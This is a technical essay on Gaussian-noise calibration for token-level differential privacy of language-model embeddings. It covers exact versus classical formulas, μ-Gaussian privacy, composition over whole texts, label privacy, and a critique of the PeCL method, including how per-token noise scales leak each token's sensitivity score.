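At ε = 1, the classical formula adds 30% more noise than the guarantee requires, which reduces accuracy. At ε = 8, its noise is within 1% of the required amount, and at ε = 10 it is 3% too small. If δ stays at 1e-5, the actual ε is about 10.4 for a nominal ε of 10 and about 25.4 for a nominal ε of 20.

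Many authors have used the classical formula at settings its proof does not cover. Zhao and colleagues list twelve papers from 2014 to 2018 that added too little noise as a result. In the worst case, at ε = 31.62 and δ = 1e-4, the formula gave 30% less noise than the guarantee required.

Zhan and colleagues also use the classical formula to set the noise on each token embedding, with budgets from 1 to 10. At δ = 1e-5, this noise is enough for their guarantee to hold at budgets up to 8.43, but slightly too small above that. They give the largest budgets to the tokens they score as least sensitive, so the noise is too small only for tokens that score below about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of their tokens at smaller budgets get more noise than they need, so switching to the exact condition would probably help more than it would hurt.

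Du and colleagues calibrate their own noise exactly and use the classical formula as a baseline at budgets up to ε = 8. They note that the formula's guarantee does not extend above ε = 1, but at δ = 1e-5 it is in fact valid at ε = 8. With a guarantee for whole texts at ε = 1, exact calibration raised accuracy on SST-2, a test of whether film reviews are positive, from 57.6% to 60.2%, which is consistent with its adding 23% less noise. At ε = 8, exact calibration also scored about one point higher on two of three tasks, but the two noise scales are almost identical there, so variation between training runs is a more likely explanation.

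The exact condition gives the smallest σ for Gaussian noise, but another distribution may achieve the same ε and δ with less noise. *Mind the gap* (2026) constructs noise by mixing a Gaussian centred on zero with others whose centres depend on the sensitivity. At large ε, these mixtures have substantially lower variance than exactly calibrated Gaussian noise and come close to the theoretical optimum. Much token-level work uses ε in this range but still usually adds plain Gaussian noise.

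### μ as a limit on guessing

A single (ε, δ) pair is an incomplete description of Gaussian noise. With μ = 2, the same σ satisfies ε = 7.6 at δ = 1e-3, ε = 10 at δ = 1e-5, and ε = 11 at δ = 1e-6. If a paper reports ε = 10 without δ, readers can't tell how much noise was added, whereas μ alone is enough to determine it.

Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, made μ a privacy measure in its own right by describing what someone can infer from the output. Suppose an observer must decide whether a noised vector came from "banana" or "lup". There are two ways to be wrong. A false alarm is answering "lup" when the token was "banana", and a miss is answering "banana" when it was "lup". An observer can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. If α is the false-alarm rate, the lowest possible miss rate with Gaussian noise is

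G(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. A mechanism satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring inputs, no test has a lower miss rate than this at any α. In other words, telling the two inputs apart is at least as hard as telling from a single draw whether a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 has mean 0 or mean μ. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) likewise treats this curve as an upper bound on what an adversary can infer.

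The proof for clipped embeddings takes one step. The two possible outputs are Gaussians with the same σ and centres at most 2C apart, which is at most μ in units of σ. The exact condition of Balle and Wang follows from the same curve. Dong and colleagues show that a mechanism satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if and only if it satisfies the exact (ε, δ) condition at every ε, so the conversion loses nothing. The parameter μ also makes it easy to add up the privacy loss over many tokens.

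For each budget used above, the table below shows how well the best possible observer can distinguish two embeddings 2C apart, with δ = 1e-5 and exact noise.

| ε | μ | Correct guesses between two equally likely tokens | Detections at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 55% | 8% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 68% | 24% |
| 8 | 1.67 | 80% | 51% |
| 10 | 2.00 | 84% | 64% |
| 20 | 3.45 | 96% | 96% |

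Dong and colleagues consider μ up to 0.5 reasonably private, 1 borderline and 3 basically non-private, since at μ = 3 an observer can get both error rates down to 7%. At μ = 6, both can be as low as 0.1%. On that scale, a token-level budget of ε = 4 is borderline, 10 is weak and 20 protects very little.

Even so, at ε = 8, Gaussian noise protects far better than randomised response. With Gaussian noise the observer is right at most 80% of the time, whereas 99.97% of answers under randomised response are true. Randomised response reaches its maximum privacy loss of 8 on nearly every answer, while Gaussian noise reaches 8 only on rare outputs and has an average loss of about 1.4. The formal guarantee depends on those rare outputs, so ε overstates the typical loss under Gaussian noise.

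These percentages apply to a choice between two tokens that the observer considers equally likely. A real observer has to choose from the whole vocabulary, which is harder, but can use the surrounding text to narrow the candidates.

### Gaussian and Laplace noise

Laplace noise is the other standard choice in differential privacy. Its density has a sharp peak at zero and falls off as e^(−|x|/b), where b sets the scale. A formal advantage of Laplace noise is that it gives a guarantee with δ = 0, while Gaussian noise always needs δ > 0, as Ted points out in his blog post *The magic of Gaussian noise*.

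For embeddings, that advantage requires much more noise. Laplace noise must be scaled to the L1 distance between two embeddings, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates. After clipping, this distance can reach 2C√d, or 128C when d = 4,096. *Private Language Models via Truncated Laplacian Mechanism* uses 2C√d as the sensitivity for its Laplace baseline.

The scale b of Laplace noise must equal the L1 sensitivity divided by ε, and its standard deviation is √2 times b. At ε = 10, the standard deviation per coordinate is 18.1C for Laplace noise and 1.00C for Gaussian noise. At ε = 1, these rise to 181C and 7.46C.

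This gap arises because Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction and Laplace noise does not. With Gaussian noise, only the Euclidean distance between two embeddings matters, not whether they differ a lot in one coordinate or a little in all of them. Laplace noise easily hides a difference concentrated in one coordinate, but when the difference is spread over many coordinates, each one adds its own privacy loss, and in the worst case all 4,096 losses have the same sign and add up.

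In practice, the privacy losses of the coordinates almost never all reach their maximum at once, and much of the gap between Laplace and Gaussian noise comes from requiring δ = 0. When a difference of 2C is spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, the total loss is a sum of thousands of small random losses and is very close to normal. Laplace noise with scale b then behaves like Gaussian noise with μ = 2C/b. Matching μ = 2 would take b = C, which is a standard deviation of 1.41C. So if the designer accepts the same small δ, Laplace noise is about 40% larger than Gaussian noise rather than 18 times larger. It is still worse, and its privacy is harder to calculate exactly.

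Laplace noise also produces more large outliers than Gaussian noise. UCSB's lecture notes *Advanced Composition (Part II), Gaussian mechanism* list two advantages of Gaussian noise: it is more concentrated, and Euclidean sensitivities are often lower than L1 sensitivities. A Laplace sample lands more than five standard deviations from zero about once in 1,200 draws, so a 4,096-number embedding would contain three or four such values on average. Gaussian noise would produce one in roughly every 430 tokens.

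Laplace noise can give a lower error than Gaussian noise when the L1 and Euclidean sensitivities are close. Balle and Wang tested this on histograms, where changing one person's record lowers one count and raises another. The L1 sensitivity is then only √2 times the Euclidean one, however many bars the histogram has. At ε = 1, Laplace noise gave a lower error than exactly calibrated Gaussian noise, even after they denoised the Gaussian output. The Gaussian version became better as ε decreased. For clipped embeddings with 4,096 coordinates, the L1 sensitivity is 64 times the Euclidean one.

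### Unequal noise across coordinates

Some coordinates of an embedding may matter more to the model than others, so one could add less noise to those and more to the rest. The matrix-variate Gaussian mechanism, an earlier method for tabular data, did this with rows and columns. Du and colleagues cite a test on six features of 248 patients with liver disorders, in which the mechanism added less noise to the two most informative features and reduced the prediction error by up to 0.003 compared with equal noise.

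Du and colleagues analysed the same idea with the exact condition. They treat a text of n tokens as a matrix with n rows and d columns and generate the noise as U·Z·Vᵀ, where Z holds independent standard normal numbers. The matrix U shapes the noise across tokens and V shapes it across coordinates. The privacy loss is still normal with a variance of twice its mean, so the exact condition gives a largest permitted value of μ for any ε and δ, which they call B. Their theorem says that the noise is private if and only if

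(smallest singular value of U) × (smallest singular value of V) ≥ sensitivity / B.

A singular value is the factor by which a matrix stretches vectors in one of its principal directions, so the smallest one corresponds to the direction with the least noise. The privacy guarantee depends only on the noise in that direction. Extra noise in other directions reduces accuracy without improving the guarantee, so the total noise for a given guarantee is smallest when σ is the same in every coordinate.

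For example, suppose the device clips a single token's embedding to C = 1 and adds noise with σ = 1 to every coordinate except the first, where it uses σ = 0.5 because that coordinate is important. Clipping limits the length of an embedding but not its direction, so two tokens may differ by 2 in the first coordinate and nowhere else. For that pair, μ is 4 instead of 2, and at δ = 1e-5 the budget rises from 10 to about 24. To restore the guarantee, the device would have to raise σ on the first coordinate back to 1.

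The loose proof behind the earlier matrix method obscured this drawback and made the method's noise grow with the size of the table. For texts of 128 tokens and BERT's 768 coordinates, at ε = 8, Du and colleagues report that the method needed a variance above 100 million, compared with about 0.6 for equal noise. Models trained with it did no better than random guessing. Equal noise also gave the best accuracy in pilot experiments with their own mechanism.

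Du and colleagues allow that unequal noise might help when the function computed before the noise is simple, such as a linear regression on the small table of liver patients, or when the computation after the noise keeps the noisy rows and columns separate. A transformer's layers don't meet the second condition, because they repeatedly combine all the coordinates and tokens.

The device may also be able to add less noise if it uses more information about the embeddings than their maximum length. Suppose that in a public embedding table the first coordinate varies between −1 and 1 across the vocabulary, and the second only between −0.1 and 0.1. The second coordinate then needs only a tenth as much noise for the same protection. The device could multiply the second coordinate by ten before clipping and adding equal noise to every coordinate, and the server could divide it by ten afterwards.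 This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that a difference of the maximum length can point in any direction. The reduction in noise on a real table would depend on how unevenly the coordinates vary.

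## What a per-token guarantee covers in a whole text

The per-token guarantee applies to two texts that differ in one token. Two real messages usually differ in many tokens, and the server receives a noised vector for each token. One vector may reveal little, but the server can combine them, so the guarantee for a whole text is weaker than the per-token guarantee.

### From one token to many

Take two messages of 100 tokens that differ at every position. Laid end to end, the 100 clipped embeddings of either message form one vector of 409,600 numbers, and the device adds Gaussian noise with the same σ to every number. The privacy of the whole text therefore depends only on the distance between the two long vectors. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distances at the separate positions add up. Each is at most (2C)², so the total distance is at most √100 · 2C = 20C. Since μ is the distance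 divided by σ, n tokens give

μ(text) = √n · μ(token).

Dong and colleagues prove that releases with values μ₁, …, μₙ have a combined μ of √(μ₁² + … + μₙ²), and that no smaller value holds in general. The table converts the combined μ back to ε at δ = 1e-5, using the exact condition for Gaussian noise.

| Tokens that differ | ε for the text if each token has ε = 1 | ε for the text if each token has ε = 10 |
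|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 15.5 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 20.1 |
| 20 | 5.4 | 77.4 |
| 100 | 14.4 | 284 |
| 1,024 | 73 | 2,320 |

A simpler method is to add the per-token budgets. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* derives this in one step. If each token's output is at most e^ε times as likely under one text as under the other, then the probability of all n outputs, which is the product of the per-token probabilities, differs by a factor of at most e^(nε). So 100 tokens at ε = 1 give ε = 100 for the text. With Gaussian noise the δ values also add up, so a δ of 1e-5 per token becomes 1e-3 for the text.

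The sum of the per-token ε values is a valid but pessimistic bound, because it counts every token at its maximum privacy loss. With Gaussian noise at ε = 1, the average loss per token is only about 0.036. Over 100 tokens, the average total is 3.6 with a standard deviation of 2.7, and the text's ε of 14.4 is about four standard deviations above that average. At ε = 10, the average loss is 2 per token, or 200 for the text, with a standard deviation of 20, so the text's ε is 284.

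μ grows with the square root of the text's length, but ε grows faster. In a long text, most of ε comes from the average privacy loss, which grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

At a token budget of 1, someone guessing which of two equally likely 100-token messages was sent could be right 91% of the time, compared with 55% for a single token. At a token budget of 10, μ for the text is 20, and the guarantee gives almost no protection. These are worst cases, in which the two embeddings at every position point in opposite directions. If they were at right angles, the distance at each position would be 1.41C, and the ε of 14.4 would fall to about 9.4.

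To guarantee ε = 10 for a whole 100-token text, the device would need σ = 10C, which corresponds to a per-token ε of about 0.73. The noise in each of the 4,096 coordinates would have a standard deviation ten times the maximum length of the entire clipped embedding. Protecting the text as one unit gives the same signal-to-noise ratio. Du and colleagues' sequence-level design scales the whole matrix of embeddings to length C, so σ = C is enough for ε = 10 at any text length. But the 100 rows share that length, so each is only about C/10 long.

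A token-level ε of 10 and a text-level ε of 10 are therefore very different guarantees. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (Li, Grivet Sébert et al., 2026) makes this point about programs that rewrite text privately, some of which state ε per token and others per sentence. At a nominal ε of 1,000, one program returned a product review almost word for word, while another produced a string of unrelated words. Part of the difference comes from how tightly each program's ε was calculated.

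A fixed token budget also protects long texts less than short ones. In *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025) criticise an earlier study for applying the same word budget to texts of every length, and fix the budget per document instead. With Gaussian noise, a fixed document budget requires σ to grow with √n, where n is the number of tokens.

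In metric differential privacy, the bound depends on the distance between inputs, so the stated ε can stay the same while the bound weakens as the text gets longer. *STAMP* (2026), for example, multiplies each token's budget by the distance between the two tokens at that position and adds up the results, so the total rises with length. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* compares an author who writes "Today I feel great" with another who writes "I feel great today". In a longer sentence with the same difference in word order, the distance is larger, so the bound is weaker even though the difference in style is the same.

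### Repeated names and split words

Suppose Maria's first name appears 20 times in a letter, as one token each time. Replacing it with another name changes 20 positions, so a token budget of 1 becomes 5.4 for the name, and a budget of 10 becomes 77.4. The server can average the 20 noised vectors, which reduces the noise from σ to σ/√20. Suppose also that the token budget is 10 and that an observer knows which positions hold the name and is choosing between two equally likely names. The observer is right up to 84% of the time with one vector, and with all 20 could be wrong as rarely as once in 260,000 attempts.

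Changing a surname that the tokenizer splits into three pieces likewise changes three positions, which raises the budget ε from 1 to 1.8, or from 10 to 20.1. Du and colleagues suggest covering phrases with group privacy, a general theorem about inputs that differ in several places. In the version that Dong and colleagues prove, a change of k tokens multiplies μ by k. This bound is valid for any mechanism but too loose here, because it adds the lengths of three steps that each change one token. Each token has its own coordinates and its own noise, so the steps are at right angles and the direct distance is √3 times the length of one step, not three times. At a token budget of 10, the general theorem gives an ε of 43 for the surname, more than twice the exact value. Du and colleagues also mention the better option of calculating the phrase's sensitivity directly.

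Splitting and repetition combine, so if the three-token surname appears 20 times, 60 positions depend on it, and a token budget of 1 becomes a budget of about 10.5 for the surname. Since tokenizers tend to split rare words into more pieces, an unusual surname may get a weaker guarantee than a common one, even though it identifies its owner better. The same token budget can also protect a word more in one model than in another if their tokenizers split it into different numbers of tokens.

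### Resent prompts and training epochs

If the device sends the same prompt twice with fresh noise each time, the server receives two independently noised copies of every token. The per-token budget grows as it does for a repeated name, from 10 for one request to 15.5 for two and about 46 for ten. This can easily happen by accident, for example when an app retries after a lost connection or resends the whole conversation with every new message. An app that resends the conversation would send the first message of a ten-turn chat ten times.

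The root-of-squares rule still applies when later messages depend on earlier answers. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025), a paper on official business statistics, states that each release and its μ may depend on the outputs of earlier releases. The combined μ only has to stay under the limit in every possible case. A device could therefore keep a running total and stop sending when the total reaches the limit.

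Training usually takes several passes through the data, called epochs. If the device adds fresh noise to a patient note in each of three epochs, a token budget of 1 becomes 1.8. For a whole 100-token note, ε rises from 14.4 to about 30, because there are 300 noised vectors instead of 100. Du and colleagues trained for three epochs and updated the layers that come before the noise to improve accuracy, so they had to count each epoch. They calculated the total privacy loss numerically because they found that an approximation based on a central limit theorem for Gaussian differential privacy underestimates it. For repeated Gaussian noise on the same text, the root-of-squares rule is exact.

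Resending a text or training on it for several epochs does not increase ε if the device noises the text once, stores the result and sends that same copy every time. The server could have duplicated the first copy itself, so the later ones reveal nothing new. In training, this works only while the user's part of the model stays frozen.

Companies that collect usage statistics have long used this method, which they call memoization. *RAPPOR* (2014) describes the version that Google deployed in Chrome. Someone who answers the same yes/no question every day with fresh randomness almost certainly reveals the truth eventually. If the device instead stores one randomised answer with ε = ln 3 and always reports that answer, ε stays at ln 3 however many reports it sends. *Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (2023) notes that Microsoft also stored answers in Windows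 10, while Apple did not in a similar system.

Storing noisy vectors and reusing them also leaks information. *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (2017) points out that memoization violates differential privacy in one respect, because an observer can see that a stored response has changed, though not what the old or new value was. If Maria edits one word of a prompt and the device reuses the vectors for all the others, the server learns which word she edited. The server can also link two requests that contain the same text, since the same 4,096 noisy numbers will practically never recur by chance. *RAPPOR* handles tracking by adding a second round of randomness to the stored answer each time it is sent. If a device did the same with embeddings, averaging many requests would recover only the stored noisy vector, but the extra noise would reduce accuracy.

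The device should store a separate noised vector for each position in each text, not one for each vocabulary entry. Reusing one vector per token would avoid the extra privacy loss from the 20 repeated names, but the server would receive 20 identical vectors, revealing that the same token was in each place. The server could also distinguish with certainty between a text that uses a name twice and a text that uses two different names, so the token-level guarantee would fail.

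### Context, length and word order

The token-level guarantee holds all the other tokens fixed, but neighbouring words can reveal a hidden one, as the mention of Maria's rheumatologist did earlier. If she had asthma instead of lupus, she would probably mention a different specialist too, so the realistic alternative to her message differs in several tokens.

This problem also occurs with other kinds of data. *Quantifying Differential Privacy under Temporal Correlations* (2016) credits Kifer and Machanavajjhala with first warning that differential privacy may protect less than expected against someone who knows how the data are correlated. *Quantifying Differential Privacy in Continuous Data Release under Temporal Correlations* (2017) studies one person's data at successive times and finds that when the values are correlated, the protection of a single event can weaken over time, while the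 protection of the person's whole history remains as stated. *Quantifying Temporal Privacy Leakage in Continuous Event Data Publishing* (2022) gives an example in which three linked releases raise the real budget from ε to 3ε. A token in a text is like an event, and the text is like the history. If a fact determines three tokens, the budget for that fact is the one in the table's third row. The text-level ε remains a valid bound however many words imply the fact.

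According to the 2017 paper, researchers still disagree about what differential privacy ought to guarantee for correlated data. One can argue that it protects what a person contributes and hasn't failed if other people's records reveal the same fact. That defence is reasonable for a medical database, where a relative's record might reveal a genetic disease, but it is much weaker for a message Maria wrote herself, because the other words that reveal the fact are also hers.

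Correlation also makes it harder to protect only the sensitive words. *Context-Aware Differential Privacy for Language Modeling* (2023) argues that protecting sensitive tokens directly may not be enough, because people can express the same private information in different ways. A list of disease names would catch "I have lupus" but not "my immune system attacks my own joints and skin", which conveys similar information.

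Some sensitive content, such as the small preferences that make up an author's style, is spread over a whole text. Each token may shift the odds between two authors only slightly, but the shifts accumulate, just as the 55% for one token becomes 91% for 100. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* adds that sentence structure alone can be enough to identify an author. Methods that replace words one by one leave much of this structure in place, including sentence length. Meisenbacher and colleagues call the clues that remain "contextual vulnerability".

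Adding noise does not hide a text's length, because the server can count the vectors it receives. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* shows that a mechanism of this kind cannot satisfy local differential privacy for texts of different lengths. Let S be the set of all outputs with four vectors. A four-token text produces an output in S with probability 1, and a five-token text does so with probability 0. The definition then requires 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, which only δ = 1 satisfies. Authors therefore usually restrict the guarantee to texts of equal length.

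The guarantee for a three-token surname applies only to comparisons with other three-token surnames, so it doesn't stop the server from ruling out "Smith" if that name is a single token. A device could hide the number of tokens by padding every message to a fixed length with a filler token and adding noise to the filler as well. But the server must not learn which positions are filler, so the model would have to process pure noise there, and every message would take as much data as the longest one allowed.

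Even with padding, a small edit can change many positions. If Maria inserts "severe" before "lupus", every later token moves one place to the right. If each word is one token, moving "today" from the front of "Today I feel great" to the end changes all four positions. A token budget of 1 then gives a budget of about 2.2 for the whole change, and a token budget of 10 gives about 24. The same move in "Today I feel great and will get a coffee" changes nine positions, which raises these budgets to about 3.4 and 43.

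### Labels and training targets

When a hospital sends noised embeddings to an outside trainer, the noise protects only information that reaches the trainer through those embeddings. The trainer also needs the right answer for each example, which for a classifier is a label, such as the ward a note belongs to. Du and colleagues point out that a label can often be public, as when it only marks a film review as positive or negative. Their basic guarantee compares texts with the same label, so it doesn't cover anything the label reveals about the text. If the label is "rheumatology", the trainer learns something about Maria's illness without looking at the embeddings.

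For sensitive labels, Du and colleagues use randomised response, the survey method in which people sometimes give a false answer. With k possible labels, the user sends the true one with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

and otherwise picks one of the others at random. The label's ε is then added to that of the text. In their comparison with DP-SGD, users kept the true label 90% of the time. For a task with two labels this costs ln 9, or about 2.2. When there are many possible labels, the user can first rule out unlikely ones with public knowledge.

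This works well for two labels but badly for a whole vocabulary. A language model learns by predicting tokens, so its labels are tokens. With Llama 3's 128,256 tokens, a budget of 10 per label would preserve the true token only 15% of the time, and a budget of 1 about once in 47,000 times. Keeping 90% of the labels correct takes a budget of about 14 per label. A 100-token note has 99 next-token labels, so simple addition gives a total budget of almost 1,400 for the note.

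The standard training loss uses every token as a target (*Provably Confidential Language Modelling*, 2022), so the trainer receives the text itself if the user doesn't randomise the labels. Gu and colleagues use the same kind of loss to train a soft prompt, a set of learned vectors that the server puts before the noised text. The server optimises these vectors against the true sequence. This is harmless for public text, one of the sources they consider, but not for users' private text.

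Du and colleagues make a stronger claim about masked-word training, the method used for BERT. The trainer hides some tokens in a text and teaches the model to guess them from the rest. In their noisy version the loss is

L = −Σ log Pr[xᵢ | M(f(X̂))],

where X̂ is the text with the masked tokens removed, f produces the embeddings, M adds the noise, and the sum runs over the masked tokens xᵢ. They argue that this does not breach privacy, because the training is post-processing and uses no labels.

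The post-processing argument fails if an untrusted trainer computes this loss on private text. Post-processing covers only calculations that don't use the private data again, and this loss uses the masked tokens xᵢ without noise. The user's noise can't protect those tokens, because masking removed them from the vectors before the user added it. The unmasked tokens keep their guarantee for that pass, apart from what the neighboring masked tokens reveal about them.

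BERT's standard training masks 15% of the tokens. If the trainer sees a new random choice of these tokens in each epoch, it will have read about 39% of a text in the clear after three epochs and 80% after ten. The experiment by Du and colleagues exposed no one, because it used about 600 million words of public Wikipedia text. It shows that this kind of training can help a model cope with noise, but the privacy claim should not be extended to private documents.

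One way to repair the method is the U-shaped split described earlier, in which the client keeps the last layers and the targets. The client must then send gradients back to the server, and because these depend on the clean targets, they need their own clipping and noise. Alternatively, the server could find the row of the embedding table nearest to each noised vector and use that row's token as the target. This only post-processes the noised vectors, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, but if the noise hides most tokens, most of the targets will be wrong.

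### Protection from the trainer and protection from the public

DP-SGD adds noise to the gradients, which the trainer computes from the loss, so its guarantee covers the text, the labels and the next-token targets together. The guarantee is usually defined for datasets that differ in one whole example, so it doesn't need to be converted from tokens to texts. It protects against people who see the finished model, but not against the trainer.

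*VaultGemma* (2025) presents a language model trained with differential privacy from the start, the largest such model with downloadable weights at the time. Its makers tested whether it reproduced passages from its training data and detected no memorisation, but it was less capable than models trained without privacy. Next-token prediction did not conflict with the guarantee because the organisation that trained the model was allowed to see the text.

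DP-SGD does not protect the prompts that users later send to the model. Du and colleagues attacked the noise-free embeddings of test texts from models trained with DP-SGD and recovered at least 99.8% of the tokens. Adding noise to the inputs protects both prompts and training texts from the server's operator.

Noise on the input embeddings also gives some protection from people who see only the finished model, because training on noised inputs is post-processing of those inputs. Du and colleagues tested this with membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a given text was in the training data. Without noise, two simple attacks on a film-review classifier had accuracies of 66% and 65%, where guessing would give 50%. With a token budget of 8 on the input embeddings, the accuracies fell to 54% and 50%. This is more protection than the formal guarantee would suggest, since a token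 budget of 8 guarantees very little for a whole review. However, the test covered only two simple attacks on one small task, and stronger attacks might do better.

To compare accuracy with DP-SGD, Du and colleagues had to convert their local guarantee into a central one. They used shuffling, in which an intermediary mixes the noised contributions of many users so that nobody can tell who sent which. The converted ε is much smaller than the local one, but it relies on the intermediary to mix the data honestly, and it covers only protection from people who see the shuffled data or the model. If someone can link a noised text to its sender, only the original local ε applies.

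## Giving each token its own privacy budget

A single budget for all tokens puts as much noise on "has" as on "lup". Several recent methods instead add more noise to words that look private and less to ordinary words, so the ordinary words stay readable. Zhan and colleagues built one of the most detailed designs, PeCL (privacy-enhanced continual learning). Models trained on a series of tasks tend to lose earlier skills as they learn new ones, so PeCL combines token-level noise with measures against forgetting.

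### PeCL's sensitivity score

PeCL scores each token from two measurements, surprise and specificity. Surprise is high when the language model did not expect the token after reading the words before it:

Surprise(t) = −ln P(t | preceding tokens)

Specificity is high when a token is common in only a few of the N tasks:

Specificity(t) = (average of pₙ(t) over the tasks) · ln(N / (1 + d(t)))

Here pₙ(t) is the token's count in task n divided by the count of that task's commonest token, and d(t) is the number of tasks in which pₙ(t) reaches a threshold, for example 0.2. A weight α combines the two measurements into a score between 0 and 1:

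Score = 1 − exp(−(α · Surprise + (1 − α) · Specificity))

The score then sets the token's budget:

ε = ε_lower + (ε_upper − ε_lower) · (1 − Score)²

Zhan and colleagues chose α = 0.5 and a range from 1 to 10. With those values the formulas collapse into something much simpler, because the square cancels the halves in the exponent:

ε = 1 + 9 · P · e^(−Specificity)

Specificity has little effect on the budget in this expression. With six tasks and a threshold of 0.2, specificity never exceeds 0.37, so it reduces the part of the budget above 1 by at most 31%. For a disease name that appears in one task, at 1% of the frequency of that task's most common token, the reduction is 0.3%. The budget is therefore close to 1 + 9P, where P is the probability the model gave the token.

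Improbable words are often private, but probable words can be private too. After "lup", the model may give "us" a probability of 95%, so the second half of the diagnosis gets a budget of about 9.6, close to the weakest protection available. A name that is improbable at its first mention becomes predictable later in the letter, so its budget rises. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely, either one gets a budget of 5.5, even when that one word is the whole secret. An odd but harmless adjective, however, gets the most noise.

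### From the score to the noise

PeCL sets σ with the classical formula, which is 9.69C/ε at δ = 1e-5 and gives slightly too little noise at the largest budgets. A token with score 0.9 has a budget of 1 + 9 × 0.1² = 1.09, so σ is 8.9C. A token with score 0.1 has a budget of 1 + 9 × 0.9² = 8.29, so σ is 1.17C.

| Score | Probability the model gave the token (specificity 0) | ε | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
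| 0.9 | 1% | 1.09 | 8.89C |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.25 | 2.98C |
| 0.1 | 81% | 8.29 | 1.17C |
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 0.97C |

Zhan and colleagues used δ = 1e-6, which makes every σ about 9% larger.

They do not apply the bottom row of the table. Only tokens with a score above zero get noise, so a token that scores zero gets none. This can happen when the model is so sure of a token that the computer rounds its probability to 1. It might also happen to very common words, because specificity is negative for a token that is frequent in all six tasks (ln(6/7) ≈ −0.15). If "the" were the most common token in every task, its score would be zero or below whenever the model was at least 86% sure of it.

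### What the experiment found

Zhan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on six text-classification tasks in sequence, with 3,000 examples from each. The texts were Federal Reserve statements, Yelp reviews, news articles, Amazon reviews, Reddit posts about mental illness, and emails. The table gives accuracy averaged over all six tasks after training on the last one, accuracy averaged over the whole sequence, and the change in accuracy on earlier tasks from when the model first learned them to the end of training.

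| Method | Final accuracy | Accuracy over the sequence | Change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PeCL | 0.573 | 0.535 | −0.093 |
| Replay with DP-SGD | 0.434 | 0.486 | −0.136 |
| Replay with noise on frozen embeddings | 0.376 | 0.492 | −0.121 |
| PMixED | 0.402 | 0.463 | −0.118 |
| All tasks at once, DP-SGD | 0.464 | – | – |
| All tasks at once, noise on frozen embeddings | 0.489 | – | – |

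Replay means keeping some old examples and mixing them into later training. PMixED is an earlier method that gives token-level privacy to a model's next-token predictions.

PeCL's large lead probably reflects differences in noise more than differences in forgetting. Zhan and colleagues treat training on all tasks at once as an upper bound, since a model trained that way has nothing to forget, yet PeCL beat both versions of it by at least eight points. They ran each baseline with the settings from its original paper, so they did not compare the methods at equal privacy. Equal privacy would be hard to define anyway, because DP-SGD protects a whole training example and PeCL protects a single token.

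The main results table lists PeCL's accuracy on the third task as 0.769, but the ablation table and three others list it as 0.869. Only 0.869 is consistent with the reported average of 0.573. With 0.769, the average would be 0.557, still well above the baselines.

Task order matters more. With the sequence reversed, PeCL's final accuracy was 0.528, ten points above the best baseline. In a shuffled order it fell to 0.428, just below replay with DP-SGD at 0.434, and PeCL also forgot more. Zhan and colleagues describe their method as consistently better across all three orders, but their per-task table does not support this.

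PeCL's ablations changed one component at a time. Replacing token-level noise with sentence-level noise lowered accuracy over the sequence from 0.535 to 0.473, and removing the module that protects and erases memories lowered it to 0.465. Within that module, removing only the penalty on changing important weights gave 0.496, and removing only the unlearning term gave 0.524. None of these tests isolates the effect of the varying budgets, since switching to sentence-level noise also changes the unit of protection. A test that isolates it would give every token the same budget and keep the rest of PeCL unchanged.

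The unlearning term is meant to make the model forget tokens that score above 0.6. It multiplies each such token's prediction loss by the amount by which its score exceeds 0.6, then adds the result to the total loss that training minimises. As printed, this would teach the model to predict sensitive tokens better, so the formula needs a minus sign to do what the text describes. The code may have one, but the experiments can't show whether it does, because Zhan and colleagues ran no membership inference or data extraction attacks. They list this among their limitations, along with a heuristic score and a privacy budget that accumulates over long texts. Their formula for a text's total budget is also looser than the sum of the token budgets, because it adds a positive term to that sum.

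### The noise scale reveals the score

The privacy proof for PeCL bounds the distance between two clipped embeddings by 2C and then applies the Gaussian mechanism with a single σ, even though σ depends on the token. If "lup" has a score of 0.9 and "the" has a score of 0.1, their noised vectors have different noise scales as well as different centres, and the proof accounts only for the different centres.

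Anyone who receives the vector can estimate σ from its length. Each of the 4,096 coordinates has fresh noise with the same σ, so dividing the length by 64 (the square root of 4,096) gives an estimate with a standard error of about 1.1%. The embedding has little effect on this estimate because its squared length is at most C², while that of the noise is at least 3,800C². A token with score 0.9 produces a vector about 569C long, and a token with score 0.1 produces one about 75C long. These lengths vary by only about 6C and 1C, respectively, from one draw to the next, so the two are easy to tell apart.

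For a vector that came from the low-scoring token, the average privacy loss between these two tokens is about 6,300, compared with a nominal budget of 8.29. In 4,096 dimensions, even tiny differences in noise scale cause substantial privacy loss. If two tokens had the same embedding and their noise scales differed by 0.3%, that difference alone would use up a budget of 1 at δ = 1e-5. A 1% difference would use up a budget of about 4.

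The observer can recover the score from σ to within about 0.01, and from the score the probability the model gave the token. If the server has the scoring model and can guess the words before the hidden one, it can compute the probability of every candidate and discard those that don't match. For example, if "lup" had a probability of 1% after "Maria has" and "asthma" had 3%, their noise scales would be 8.9C and 7.6C, more than ten standard errors apart. The attack works poorly on rare words because all tokens with a probability below about 0.1% get almost the same noise, so the observer learns only that the word was unexpected.

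A token's surprise also depends on the preceding text, so the amount of noise on one token carries information about others. For example, "us" is nearly certain after "lup" and unlikely after most other tokens. Little noise on the vector for "us" is therefore evidence about the token before it, no matter how much noise that token's own vector has.

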